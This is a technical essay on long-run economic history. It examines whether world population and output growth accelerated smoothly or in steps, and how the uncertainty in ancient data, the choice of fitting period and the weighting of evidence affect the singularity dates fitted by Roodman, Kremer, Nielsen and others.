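So growth seems to have risen by about 70 percent. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano observes that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the middle figure would overturn this result, and that the real error could easily be larger. The table shows how the result changes when only that figure changes.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth before | Growth after | Implied B |
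|---|---|---|---|
| 112 million | 0.033% | 0.091% | 0.40 |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.22 |
| 237 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 |
| 252 million | 0.041% | 0.037% | −0.05 |

The last column gives the scale effect, B, of the smooth curve through all three points. On this curve, size^(−B) changes by the same amount every year. The year 1 comes 10,000 years into the 11,499-year span, so B must be the one value for which 87 percent of the total change in size^(−B) has happened by then.

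Growth slowed after the year 1 if the true population that year was 50 percent larger than Roodman's estimate, but the growth rate almost tripled if the population was a third smaller. The growth rates before and after the year 1 are equal if the population was about 237 million, 41 percent above the estimate.

A total of 252 million in the year 1 is possible. Maddison tended to prefer higher estimates for Asia in that year than those in the atlas, and HYDE gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for world population. But the atlas's figure for the year 1000 is 265 million, so population would have hardly grown in a thousand years. Roodman's table already has population constant at 190 million from the year 200 to the year 500, which makes such slow growth less surprising.

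Even the lowest population in the table doesn't produce the B of 0.55 that Roodman prefers for world output. A smooth curve with that B, drawn through the first and last points, would pass through only 77 million in the year 1. Kremer's hyperbola would pass through 29 million, about a sixth of the estimate. Plagues and wars can push actual populations far from a smooth curve, so this does not refute either model. But taken at face value, the three figures suggest that growth accelerated much less before 1500 than either model describes.

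### Roodman's checks with altered figures

Roodman tested how far errors in the old data could change his results. He used HYDE's stated uncertainties, which fall from 100 percent in 10,000 BCE to 75 percent in the year 1, 25 percent in 1700 and 1 percent in 2000. He first lowered every output figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63 percent and the one for the year 1 by 53 percent. Separately, he raised all the original figures in the same way, which multiplied those two by 2.7 and 2.1. He had already used the uncertainties to give the oldest observations a third of the weight of the newest.

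| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Raising the early figures increases B because it brings the ancient economy closer in size to the modern one. The growth rate then has to rise more steeply with size to cover the same range.

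The first check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test for an error in just one of them. When Roodman raises the figures, the growth of output between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 falls only from 49-fold to about 38-fold, because the figures for both dates rise. Raising only the year 1 figure by half would increase that growth to about 73-fold and reduce growth over the following centuries by the same factor.

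An error like that would probably not change his date for the explosion much, because growth after 1500 strongly influences the fit. Both checks therefore support his claim that the projected date doesn't depend on fine details of the ancient data, but neither shows that growth was accelerating before 1500.

Switching to De Long's series tests little besides how the missing incomes were estimated, because De Long based his early figures on Kremer's population series. Growth also did not explode by 2022, the median predicted date.

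### Radiocarbon and DNA

Archaeologists can estimate changes in ancient populations without the atlas by radiocarbon dating charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people should leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from each century roughly shows how a region's population rose and fell. Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the DNA of living people, because a population that was once small passes on less genetic variety.

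Garfinkel looked at several such datasets, including some he believed economists had not analyzed before. According to Christiano's summary of his findings, the radiocarbon data often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and population may have doubled about every 2,000 years over the whole period. If it then doubled every 500 to 2,000 years between 1 and 1500 CE, growth may not have sped up at all.

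That average is close to the atlas's, in which population doubles about every 1,850 years before the year 1. If the radiocarbon data are right, they confirm roughly how much population grew in those ten thousand years and also show that the growth was uneven. Both separate steps and a noisy curve can explain the uneven timing.

The archaeological papers usually link each burst of growth to the start of intensive agriculture in the region. Christiano was not convinced, because in most cases people there were already farming and the papers didn't explain why growth took off when it did. He suspected that the turning point was just when the population line began to rise. Garfinkel didn't know whether archaeologists define intensive agriculture independently of population growth, but he agreed that choosing the date after seeing the data would be suspicious.

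Christiano has a more basic doubt about using dated remains to measure changes in growth. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind. A settled village may leave far more datable material than a band of foragers of the same size, so the count could jump at the start of farming even if the population didn't. This makes the method least reliable at the transitions researchers want to study. He expected that looking more closely would make him distrust the radiocarbon data for this purpose, as it already had with the genetic data.

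Garfinkel acknowledged that there were several skeptical papers and that he hadn't studied the debate in enough depth. Researchers accept radiocarbon counts as a guide to population more widely than the genetic estimates. Still, he gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence on whether growth followed a single curve or a few steps, and he thought the other datasets probably provide none. He also expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz, then in progress, to replace most of his work on the archaeological data.

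In his summary, Garfinkel says that the best-grounded datasets are "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth. Because there is a one-in-three chance that even the best of them is uninformative, this tension is only a slight reason to doubt Kremer's hyperbola, and an even slighter reason to doubt weaker forms of acceleration, in which B is positive but well below 1.

Christiano thought that only China's population series could count as evidence by itself. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a series of separate exponentials would, but gave no calculation. But Garfinkel recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. Better figures than the atlas's may be possible, since Guinnane mentions that the historian Kent Deng argues McEvedy and Jones ignored usable Chinese sources.

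### The argument from long averages

Christiano also distrusts the figures for the years 1 to 1500, but he argues in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that growth must nevertheless have sped up. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had already been growing at that rate since 10,000 BCE. Before the year 1 it would then have grown by a factor of

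5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

Ancient population figures are not that uncertain. If population had grown by that factor to reach 168 million in the year 1, only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE, although humans had already spread to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania by then.

But the factor depends heavily on the growth assumed. Fivefold growth matches output in Roodman's table, but population grew only 3.6-fold between 1 and 1700, which gives a factor of about 1,800. Ending the period at 1500 gives about 600. Both are still far above the 42-fold growth in his table. If the figure for 10,000 BCE alone were to explain the gap, it would have to be at least 14 times too high.

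An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could explain the gap much more easily, because it affects growth both before and after that date. Christiano concedes that if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, constant growth would imply about a 100-fold rise before the year 1, which he finds far more plausible. If the population in the year 1 was 252 million, constant growth would imply a 40-fold rise before that date, while the actual rise from 4 million would be 63-fold, leaving no acceleration to explain.

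The choice of 1500 or 1700 therefore matters. Christiano says that anyone who believes in two separate revolutions has to date the start of the industrial one to 1500 or earlier, so both sides expect faster growth after 1500. His argument is convincing against the idea that growth stayed constant until 1700, but much weaker against the idea that it stayed constant, on average, from the first farmers until 1500.

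Some broad differences in growth are too large for errors in the ancient figures to explain. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population grew by about 0.041 percent a year. Doubling or halving the starting figure changes that rate only to 0.035 or 0.047 percent. From 1500 to 1820, population growth in Roodman's table averaged 0.27 percent a year, more than six times the earlier rate.

Whether or not Deevey's figures are right, growth before farming must also have been much slower than growth after it. At 0.041 percent a year, a single person would have four million descendants in about 37,000 years, and by 10,000 BCE humans had existed for far longer than that.

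Discarding the unreliable figures barely changes Christiano's opinion, because they were also some of the main evidence against a single curve. In those figures, growth between the years 1 and 1500 looks slow for an accelerating process. Without them, he returns to his original preference for the simpler model. Garfinkel instead concludes that researchers are in "a state of significant ignorance" about premodern growth.

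Christiano accepts that his view would be weaker if growth before farming was zero, but he thinks it was slow and positive. Deevey's figures show growth of about 0.0004 percent a year between one million and 10,000 BCE, though this comes largely from the areas and densities Deevey assumed.

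## How the fit changes with the period chosen

Researchers who accept the same ancient figures can still get different results if they fit different years. A short calculation with population figures shows how much this choice matters.

### Estimating the scale effect by hand

In the equation behind the 1960 forecast, the growth rate equals s × size^B. Write the equation once for an earlier period and once for a later one, then divide the second by the first. The constant s cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

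B ≈ ln(later growth rate / earlier growth rate) / ln(later size / earlier size)

The result is approximate because it uses one figure for size in each period, though size changes during the period. A reasonable choice is the geometric mean of the first and last sizes, which is the square root of their product.

In Roodman's table, world population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1. That is 0.0374 percent a year, at a typical size of √(4 × 168), or about 26 million. Between 1500 and 1820 it grows from 438 million to 1,042 million, which is 0.271 percent a year at a typical size of 676 million. So

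B ≈ ln(0.271 / 0.0374) / ln(676 / 26) = 1.98 / 3.26 ≈ 0.61

Solving the equation exactly for the same two periods gives 0.56, so the shortcut is good enough for a rough check. It would be much less accurate using the population at the start of each period, which gives 0.42, or at the end, which gives 1.09.

The same steps for recent decades give a negative value. Population grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1960 to 1980, at about 3.7 billion people, and by 1.19 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, at about 6.8 billion:

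B ≈ ln(1.19 / 1.89) / ln(6.8 / 3.7) ≈ −0.75

| Earlier period | Later period | Growth per year | Typical population (millions) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1500–1820 | 0.037% → 0.271% | 26 → 676 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1–1500 | 0.037% → 0.064% | 26 → 271 | 0.23 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 1–1000 | 0.121% → 0.046% | 92 → 211 | −1.17 |
| 1500–1820 | 1820–1913 | 0.271% → 0.584% | 676 → 1,367 | 1.09 |
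| 1960–1980 | 2000–2019 | 1.89% → 1.19% | 3,675 → 6,805 | −0.75 |

All five values come from the same table of figures, and they range from strong deceleration to a curve steeper than Kremer's hyperbola. B for world output varies similarly, from 0.56 for the periods in the first row to −0.12 for those in the last.

Part of this spread is noise, because when the two periods are close in size, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any error. If the ratio of growth rates is wrong by 10 percent, B changes by 0.03 in the first row but by 0.14 in the fourth. Widely separated periods give a steadier answer, but only because they average over everything in between, including a thousand years in which growth slowed.

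### Roodman's four samples

Roodman fitted his model of world output to four versions of the record. Two start in one million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each start date, one version uses every yearly figure after 1950 and the other uses only one per decade. The table also includes his fit to data ending in 2000 and the fit for population.

| Series | First date | Figures after 1950 | B | Median year of explosion |
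|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000,000 BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output | 1,000,000 BCE | one per decade | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output | 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output (preferred) | 10,000 BCE | one per decade | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output, ending in 2000 | 10,000 BCE | one per decade | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Population | 10,000 BCE | one per decade | 0.56 | 2175 |

B is positive in every row, and in all four main samples a statistical test clearly rejects exponential growth in favor of acceleration. This is the most stable result in the table, but as Garfinkel pointed out, a single jump in growth would also make B positive.

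The size of B is less stable. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.63 across the four main samples, while each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05. A standard error measures the uncertainty within one sample, and here the choice of sample matters more. The dates for world output span 42 years, from 2031 to 2073, although the preferred date has a standard error of 8 years.

The hand formula shows why an earlier start raises B. Between one million and 10,000 BCE, output in Roodman's table grew by about 0.00035 percent a year. From then until the year 1, it grew about 110 times as fast, and the economy was typically about 40 times as large as in the earlier period. Comparing these two periods gives a B of 1.28, well above the value for the rest of the record, so including the older period raises the overall estimate. But the data for those 990,000 extra years consist of only three observations,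 all from Deevey.

The date depends more on whether the modern figures are yearly or one per decade than on whether the sample starts in one million BCE or 10,000 BCE. With yearly figures, the date is 19 years later in the samples that start in one million BCE and 26 years later in those that start in 10,000 BCE. The model uses each observation as evidence of growth since the previous one. In the sample that starts in 10,000 BCE, yearly figures give 97 intervals between observations, and 69 of them fall after 1950, in less than 1 percent of the time covered. With one figure per decade, 7 of the 35 intervals fall after 1950.

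If the model were exactly right, the spacing of the observations wouldn't matter. Roodman is suspicious of short swings in the yearly figures, which is a sensible reason to prefer wider spacing, but having fewer observations also makes a bad fit harder to detect. The samples with yearly figures fail his test of whether outcomes are spread as the model predicts. Those with one figure per decade pass, though he notes that this may be only because they are smaller. All four samples, including the one he prefers, fail a test of whether the errors are independent.

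Some results depend even more on the spacing of the data. For an economy that starts from the output of 10,000 BCE, the model with yearly figures gives a 15 percent chance of never taking off. With one figure per decade, the chance is about 2 in 10 billion. When the sample starts in one million BCE and uses yearly figures, the model gives our ancestors a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Conclusions about whether history was bound to lead to rapid growth therefore depend on details of the data set that are unrelated to early history. However, all four fits make an eventual explosion nearly certain for an economy that starts from 2019 output.

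The predicted date of the explosion also depends on where the output series ends. It is 2031 if the series stops in 2000 and 2047 if it continues to 2019. Adding 19 years of data therefore delays the predicted explosion by 16 years, leaving it 28 years after the end of the series instead of 31.

Population and output have almost the same B, but their dates are 128 years apart. The date also depends on how fast the series is growing now, since on a smooth curve the time left is

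1 / (B × current growth rate)

World output grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. At that rate, this gives 43 years if B is 0.63 and 63 years if B is 0.43, so the date would be uncertain by two decades even if the growth rate were measured perfectly.

The separate fits also contradict one another. Roodman obtained a B of 1.70 and a date of 2028 for world output per person. If output per person became infinite in 2028, total output would too, so that date and the 2047 date for total output cannot both be right. He considers the fit for output per person poor. When he ran that model forward from 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated economy exploded before 6600 BCE.

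AI Impacts calculated which date the trend pointed to at different stages of history, and the forecasts did not settle on one date as the record got longer. Between about the years 0 and 500, the trend pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000. From 500 to 1000 it pointed to about 2100, and from 1300 to 1950 it pointed to the later twentieth century.

### A regression that ends in 1700

All of Roodman's samples include the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel's population regression stops in 1700. It gives an interval for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer's value of 1 is far above that interval, and Roodman's 0.55 is just above it. The hand formula gives a B of 0.28 when it compares growth before the year 1 with growth from then until 1700.

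In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel defends the early end date for studying what caused the industrial revolution. He argues that such a study should look mainly at the centuries before it, because only Kremer's theory requires growth to have been rising throughout the farming era. He thinks someone who wants to extrapolate should use the whole record, since dropping the modern figures would throw away valuable information.

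This is a good reason to look at the earlier data separately. Roodman, replying in the comments, doubts that the earlier data are nearly all that matters for Kremer's theory. The idea that more people produce more inventions is also central to the economist Paul Romer's explanation of modern growth, so modern data can support or undermine it too.

Roodman's more important objection was that Garfinkel spent much of his essay testing whether B is 1, when rejecting that value rejects only Kremer's particular curve, not acceleration in general. Garfinkel agreed and acknowledged that mixing the two questions could mislead readers. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the text.

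He also said that accelerating growth would be supported if B did not come out significantly below 0.5, given perfectly accurate figures from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the random shocks. His own regression used ordinary random errors instead of Roodman's more careful model. Its interval is also too wide to decide much, since it is consistent both with growth that was slowing slightly and with growth that was accelerating almost as strongly as Roodman estimates.

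### Fixing the date before fitting the curve

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity in 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They used United Nations population figures and De Long's estimates of world output, both from the year 0 to 1998, along with several stock market indices.

An ordinary fit, which looks for the curve with the smallest typical error, does not work well here because many different curves have errors within a few percent of one another. For example, a later date with one exponent matches the figures about as well as an earlier date with another. The paper calls the problem "highly degenerate", meaning that the data do not single out one solution.

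Johansen and Sornette therefore chose the date first and fitted the rest of the curve around it, much as Roodman suspects von Foerster did in 1960. For population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three curves captured the acceleration, but those with later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries somewhat worse. For world output they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the fits were again satisfactory.

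When they let the computer fit the date for population, the result was 2078, outside the range of 2042 to 2062 in their main result. The exponent corresponds to a B of about 0.53. The 1960 fit, which also began at the start of the Common Era, had given 2026 and a B of about 1. The later fit included about forty more years of data, covering the first decades of slowing population growth, and gave a date about fifty years later, though the two fits also used different sources.

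Johansen and Sornette considered singularity dates estimated from simple curves unreliable and extended the equation with oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches. They argued that these waves account for much of what otherwise looks like noise. Extra terms nearly always improve a fit, as they acknowledged, so a narrower range for the date is useful only if the waves are real.

They also present it as significant that the curves for population and the economy give the same date. But they applied the curve to population itself and to the logarithm of world output. These are different equations, since growth in the second depends on the logarithm of output instead of on output. Each equation fits the data with a wide range of dates, so a date that suits both is easy to find.

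Their interpretation makes the date even harder to test. They take the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a forecast of infinite population. Population growth had already peaked about 80 years before the predicted date, which they explain as an early part of that change. On this reading, neither continued acceleration nor a slowdown beginning decades earlier would count against 2052.

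### Dividing the record into several hyperbolas

A researcher can also choose several periods and give each its own curve. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, uses the fact that the reciprocal of a hyperbola falls in a straight line:

1 / population = a − k × year

The fit gives the singularity date as a/k, so nobody has to choose it in advance. A change in the pattern appears as a bend in the line. Nielsen found three straight stretches with gaps between them. The last column is calculated from his values of a and k.

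| Stretch | Growth per year, start → end | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010% → 0.252% | about 103 BCE |
| 500–1200 | 0.066% → 0.123% | 2013 |
| 1400–1950 | 0.157% → 1.142% | 2037 |

Nielsen calls the periods outside the three stretches of hyperbolic growth demographic transitions. In the first, from 500 BCE to 500 CE, growth fell by about three-quarters. He attributes the second, from 1200 to 1400, to five disasters, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. The third began around 1950 and continues. Because the three stretches cover 89 percent of the past 12,000 years, he concludes that population growth was hyperbolic and remarkably stable.

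The 89 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. Each stretch has its own a and k, and he chose five boundary dates, so the description uses 11 adjustable numbers. A single hyperbola uses two, and Hanson's preferred model of separate growth modes uses eight. None of the 11 describes the gaps. The earliest hyperbola reaches infinity around 103 BCE, so the record had to leave it before then. A method that classifies every such departure as a transition will find hyperbolic growth in almost any series that accelerates for a while.

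The boundaries also change the date. Nielsen's single line from 500 to 2015 reaches zero in 2078. Splitting it in the late Middle Ages and stopping in 1950 gives 2037 instead. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) fits one hyperbola to Maddison's population figures since the year 1, which gives 2045. The corresponding curve for world output gives 1979. The equation gives negative output for every later year, so output cannot have stayed close to that curve, contrary to the abstract's claim.

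Nielsen uses the straight lines to argue against separate eras of growth. He finds no takeoff during the industrial revolution and sees no sense in cutting a straight line into pieces and giving each its own cause. That is a fair warning against reading a takeoff into the ordinary graph of a hyperbola, which always seems to turn sharply upward near its end. But the reciprocal graph makes early changes look enormous and leaves changes in the last few centuries almost invisible unless that part of the graph is enlarged. When population doubles from 4 million to 8 million, the line drops almost a thousand times as far as when it doubles from 3.8 billion to 7.6 billion.

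### Counting in years or in doublings

Every fit gives some parts of history more influence than others. Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed about how to weight them, and a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traced the dispute to different expectations about when growth speeds up. In the commenter's summary, Garfinkel's regressions weight every year equally, which is right if an acceleration is equally likely in any year. Christiano, by the same account, argues for weighting every doubling equally, which is right if an acceleration tends to come once in a certain number of doublings. A fast-growing century then provides more evidence than a slow one.

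The table shows how the two rules divide up world output in Roodman's series.

| Period | Share of years | Doublings of output | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 83% | 5.6 | 36% |
| 1–1500 | 12% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 1500–2019 | 4% | 8.1 | 52% |

If every year counts equally, the fit depends mostly on data from ancient farming societies, which are the least reliable and show slow, uneven growth. Steady growth followed by a late jump describes this record well, which favors separate steps. A single curve does better if every doubling counts equally, because more than half of the weight then falls on the period since 1500, and growth clearly accelerated for most of that time.

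Christiano therefore gives about equal weight to the time before 10,000 BCE, the time from then to 1500, and the time since. In Roodman's table, output doubled 5, 7.4 and 8.1 times in these periods. On this view, the long dispute about farming societies before 1500 concerns only about a third of the evidence on whether growth rose in steps or along a curve.

Christiano also objects to running a regression on yearly growth rates at all. He wants to know how long one should expect to wait for a significant acceleration, so he would start from a moment in history, look a few doublings ahead, and check whether growth had sped up. A regression addresses this only indirectly and is more affected by noise. Garfinkel replied that, given accurate data, the best approach would be a regression that allows both exponential and accelerating growth, because one unusually fast millennium could be chance.

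Counting by doublings doesn't favor the single curve in every period. Christiano's check, applied to 1960, shows that growth slowed from 4.3 percent a year in the first two decades to 3.7 percent in the last two. Output doubled just over three times from 1960 to 2019, a fifth of all its doublings since 10,000 BCE. Those years are only 0.5 percent of the time since then, so the slowdown looks like a brief interruption when counting by years. Counting by doublings gives the most weight to the acceleration after 1500, and therefore also to its apparent end. Christiano accepts part of this, and says that decades of stagnation should raise the estimated chance of more stagnation.

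The better rule depends on what causes growth to speed up. If larger economies produce more inventions, doublings are the natural unit, but the fit is supposed to test whether they do. Someone who already believes in this feedback has a reason to count in the way that favors it. Kremer gave longer intervals extra weight, which is close to counting by years. Dropping that weight lowered B for the data to 1960 but raised it for the full period, so the effect can go either way.

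### Graphs that count down to a singularity

The way a chart is drawn can also reflect a choice of period. Roodman introduces his study with a graph of world output against the number of years until 2050, with logarithmic scales on both axes. On this graph, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations around a straight line.

As on Alexander's chart of doubling times, the logarithmic scale stretches out the most recent decades, and 2050 is infinitely far to the right. A straight line on this graph represents a superexponential curve that becomes infinite in exactly 2050, because under the equation, size is proportional to (time left)^(−1/B). The slope of the line determines B, but the person who drew the graph chose 2050 when setting up the axis.

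The line changes with the date chosen for the axis. The table shows three curves, each using a different date, that all match Roodman's output figures exactly in 10,000 BCE and 2019.

| | Roodman's figure | Axis ends in 2030 | Axis ends in 2050 | Axis ends in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Output in the year 1 | 78 | 25 | 39 | 68 |
| Output in 1500 | 274 | 193 | 415 | 1,005 |
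| Output in 1913 | 2,767 | 1,957 | 5,070 | 12,242 |

(Output in billions of 1990 dollars.)

The 2030 curve fits the figures for 1500 and 1913 best, and the 2100 curve fits the figure for the year 1 best. The 2100 curve misses the 1913 figure by a factor of more than four, so the data provide some evidence about the date. But output rises by a factor of 46,000 over the whole graph, so an error of that size covers only about a seventh of the height on a logarithmic scale. The errors of the other two curves are smaller and would be easy to overlook.

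The graph can therefore show that some accelerating curve roughly fits, but it is a poor way to show when that curve ends. Roodman uses it only as an illustration and estimates the date separately. In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), Alexander writes that he chose 2020 as the end date of his own chart arbitrarily, so that he could use a logarithmic scale. He adds that a graph against the size of the economy, which has no built-in end date, shows a similar pattern.

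### Limiting the choice

The most direct safeguard is to choose the period for a reason that does not depend on the result. Roodman suggests leaving out the earliest figures because language may have emerged only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, letting people share ideas in ways earlier humans could not, so one model may not suit both eras. But this reason doesn't justify starting at 10,000 BCE in particular, since Deevey's estimate for 25,000 BCE also falls after the emergence of language, and Roodman's shorter samples leave it out. Anyone choosing a period now already knows roughly what the record looks like, so a stated reason can reduce the freedom to pick a period that gives a preferred result, but not remove it.

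Reporting several periods partly makes up for this. Roodman's preferred fit gives a date of 2047, plus or minus 8 years, and his other samples show that the uncertainty is larger than that. A thorough comparison would also include periods chosen by people who doubt the curve, such as Garfinkel's, which ends in 1700, or one that begins in 1960.

Testing a fit on later data is a stricter check because that data could not have influenced the choice of period. Roodman repeated his analysis, predicting each observation from earlier ones alone. Before about 1500, there was often too little data for the method to work. After that, output was above the predictions in the first century of the industrial revolution and has been below them since 1960, a pattern that was clearer than in his full fit.

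The fit that stops in 2000 can be tested in a similar way. A smooth curve with its B of 0.60 and its date of 2031 has output growing almost fivefold between 2000 and 2019, while actual output doubled. The model itself includes random shocks, so its predictions are less definite than a smooth curve, but this is a large miss over a period with good data.

The curves for all four main samples can soon be tested in the same way. For 2030, the smooth curves imply growth of 6.4, 14.4, 5.4 and 10.7 percent a year, in the order of the earlier table. The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, but even the lowest is well above the recent average of 3.7 percent. If world output is still growing at 3 or 4 percent a year in the early 2030s, growth will be slower than all four curves imply, whichever period is chosen.

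## Whether growth returns to a trend after departing from it

World output has grown more slowly than the fitted curves since about 1960. Someone who believes in a single accelerating curve can reply that this is temporary and output will catch up. How likely that is depends on whether growth usually returns to its earlier path after departing from it. Researchers have studied this in interest rates, in the growth of individual countries and in annual records going back to the Middle Ages.

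### Three patterns that look alike

Trend reversion is the tendency of a series to return to its earlier path after a shock. Suppose an economy growing by 2 percent a year has reached a size of 100 when a war destroys a tenth of it. Without the war, it would have reached 122 ten years later. To get from 90 to 122 in that time, it has to grow by 3.1 percent a year, after which growth falls back to 2 percent. If it grows by only 2 percent a year from the start, it stays a tenth below its old path permanently.

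Regression to the mean concerns growth rates. Suppose income per person in one country grows by 7 percent a year for a decade, while the average across countries is 2 percent. Some of that lead probably comes from luck or temporary circumstances. If 30 percent of a lead usually carries over to the next decade, the best guess for the country's growth in that decade is 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 percent a year. Growth slows sharply, but income, which nearly doubled in the first decade, keeps rising from its new level.

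Measurement errors can make both patterns appear where neither exists. Suppose the true population at three dates is 100, 120 and 144, growing 20 percent each time. If someone records 132 instead of 120, growth seems to be 32 percent and then 9 percent. If someone records 108, it seems to be 8 percent and then 33 percent. A figure that is too high always raises measured growth before it and lowers measured growth after it.

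Measurement error alone can make growth appear to return strongly to trend when it never departed from it. Suppose true growth is constant, and the logarithms of three successive figures contain independent errors e₀, e₁ and e₂ of the same typical size. Measured growth is then off by e₁ − e₀ in the first period and by e₂ − e₁ in the second. Because e₁ enters these two errors with opposite signs, the measured growth rates have a correlation of −0.5.

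### Whether shocks fade or last

Let x be the gap between the logarithm of output and its trend. A simple model of what happens to the gap is

x this year = ρ × x last year + new shock

where ρ (rho) is the share of the gap that carries over from one year to the next. With ρ = 0.7, half of any gap closes in about two years. With ρ = 0.98, that takes 34 years. A series with ρ below 1 is trend-stationary, since every shock fades in the end. With ρ = 1, the series has a unit root, and each shock changes all later values by its full amount.

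Economists test for a unit root by assuming that ρ is 1 and checking whether the data are inconsistent with that. Even if the data are consistent with it, ρ may be slightly below 1, because fifty years of a series with ρ = 0.98 look much like fifty years of one with a unit root. Roodman notes that a line of research starting with Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser in 1982 supports a unit root for income per person in frontier economies, and that other researchers dispute this. If there is a unit root, a rich country that loses a tenth of its income in a slump has no tendency to make up the loss, even if it soon grows at its usual rate again.

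On an accelerating curve, by contrast, a shock leaves the economy further and further behind its original path. On a hyperbola, size is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity date. If a disaster halves the economy when 100 years remain, the time left doubles to 200. Fifty years later, the undisturbed economy has 50 years left and the damaged one has 150, so the damaged one is a third as large.

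| Type of growth | Size right after the shock | Size 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary, half the gap closes every 10 years | 50% | 98% |
| Exponential with a unit root | 50% | 50% |
| Hyperbola, 100 years before its singularity date | 50% | 33% |

(Size relative to the path without the shock.)

The equation for accelerating growth has no term that returns the economy to its earlier path after a shock. The growth rate immediately takes the value that goes with the economy's new size, and the singularity date moves. The equation therefore gives no reason to expect the world to make up its shortfall since 1960.

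### Seven centuries of interest rates

A unit root test can give a different result when the sample is longer. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) found this for real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*. Standard theories of finance assume that real rates return to normal after a shock, but most earlier tests could not rule out a unit root. Those tests mainly used short-term rates and rarely covered more than 150 years.

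Rogoff and colleagues calculated real interest rates on long-term government debt in eight economies, estimating expected inflation from the previous seven years of price changes. They found that real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century and return to this falling trend after a shock. Their unit-root statistic for the global series was −6.2 or lower in every version, well below the −3.48 threshold for rejecting a unit root at the 1 percent level. Half of a typical deviation from the trend disappeared within about one to three years in most periods, but this took almost seven years between 1914 and 1980.

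They also repeated a 1988 study by the economist Andrew Rose, which covered 1892 to 1970 and 1901 to 1950. They tried 16 variations and could not reject a unit root in any of them. They then generated artificial series that returned to a trend fairly quickly and had the same properties as the global series. The test detected the return to trend 63 percent of the time with 50 yearly observations, 88 percent of the time with 75, and almost always with about 700.

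The change from short-term to long-term rates could explain part of the new result. But in a follow-up, *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*, Rogoff and colleagues found that short-term rates also return to a trend over many centuries, so the length of the sample probably matters more. Sample length also affects the downward trend itself, which does not appear in data for the last 150 years, according to NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*.

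After the 2008 financial crisis, real rates fell by 3.5 percentage points within a few years. The three economists say in a VoxEU article that their trend allows for such temporary deviations. They expect rates to recover from such a sharp drop, but only to a trend that is still falling.

World output is a much harder case than interest rates. The interest-rate study draws on more than 16,000 recorded rates, while Roodman's preferred output series has 36 observations for 12,000 years. A straight line also describes the trend in interest rates fairly well over seven centuries, but researchers disagree about the shape of the trend in output.

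### Recovery from the Black Death

The Black Death is one of the few very large shocks with usable records from before and after it. England's population and real wages had returned to their 1300 levels by 1630, so its effects faded, though this took about three centuries.

Whether England also returned to its earlier trend depends on what that trend was. If its population would otherwise have stayed level, it was back on trend by 1630. If it would otherwise have grown by 0.041 percent a year, the world average between 10,000 BCE and 1500, it would have grown about 14 percent by then, so the same recovery would have left it below trend.

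Kremer's theory explains why population recovered. A plague leaves most technology intact, so the population grows back to the size the technology can support. The lasting loss is the inventions that the missing people would have made. Population therefore recovers from a plague much better in Kremer's model than in the plain equation in the table above.

Roodman's model has only one variable and leaves out this recovery. In the alternative histories it describes, an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Roodman concedes that the omission seems to make his model unrealistically unstable.

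His data could not show the recovery either. Where estimates of income per person were missing, he tied it to population, so it falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 in his series. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague. In the eight economies that Rogoff and colleagues study, population shrank by an average of 0.17 percent a year between 1318 and 1500, while total output grew by 0.14 percent. Output per person so grew by about 0.3 percent a year, compared with about 0.2 percent over the next three centuries. Someone looking only at income per person could mistake this for an early acceleration that later failed.

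The plague may have had a more lasting effect on interest rates. Tests for lasting changes detect one in Italy in 1356 and another in France in 1357, but none in the global series.

The recovery from the Black Death is also a poor precedent for the slowdown since the 1960s, because it depended on a link between income and births that no longer holds.

### How long a country's fast growth lasts

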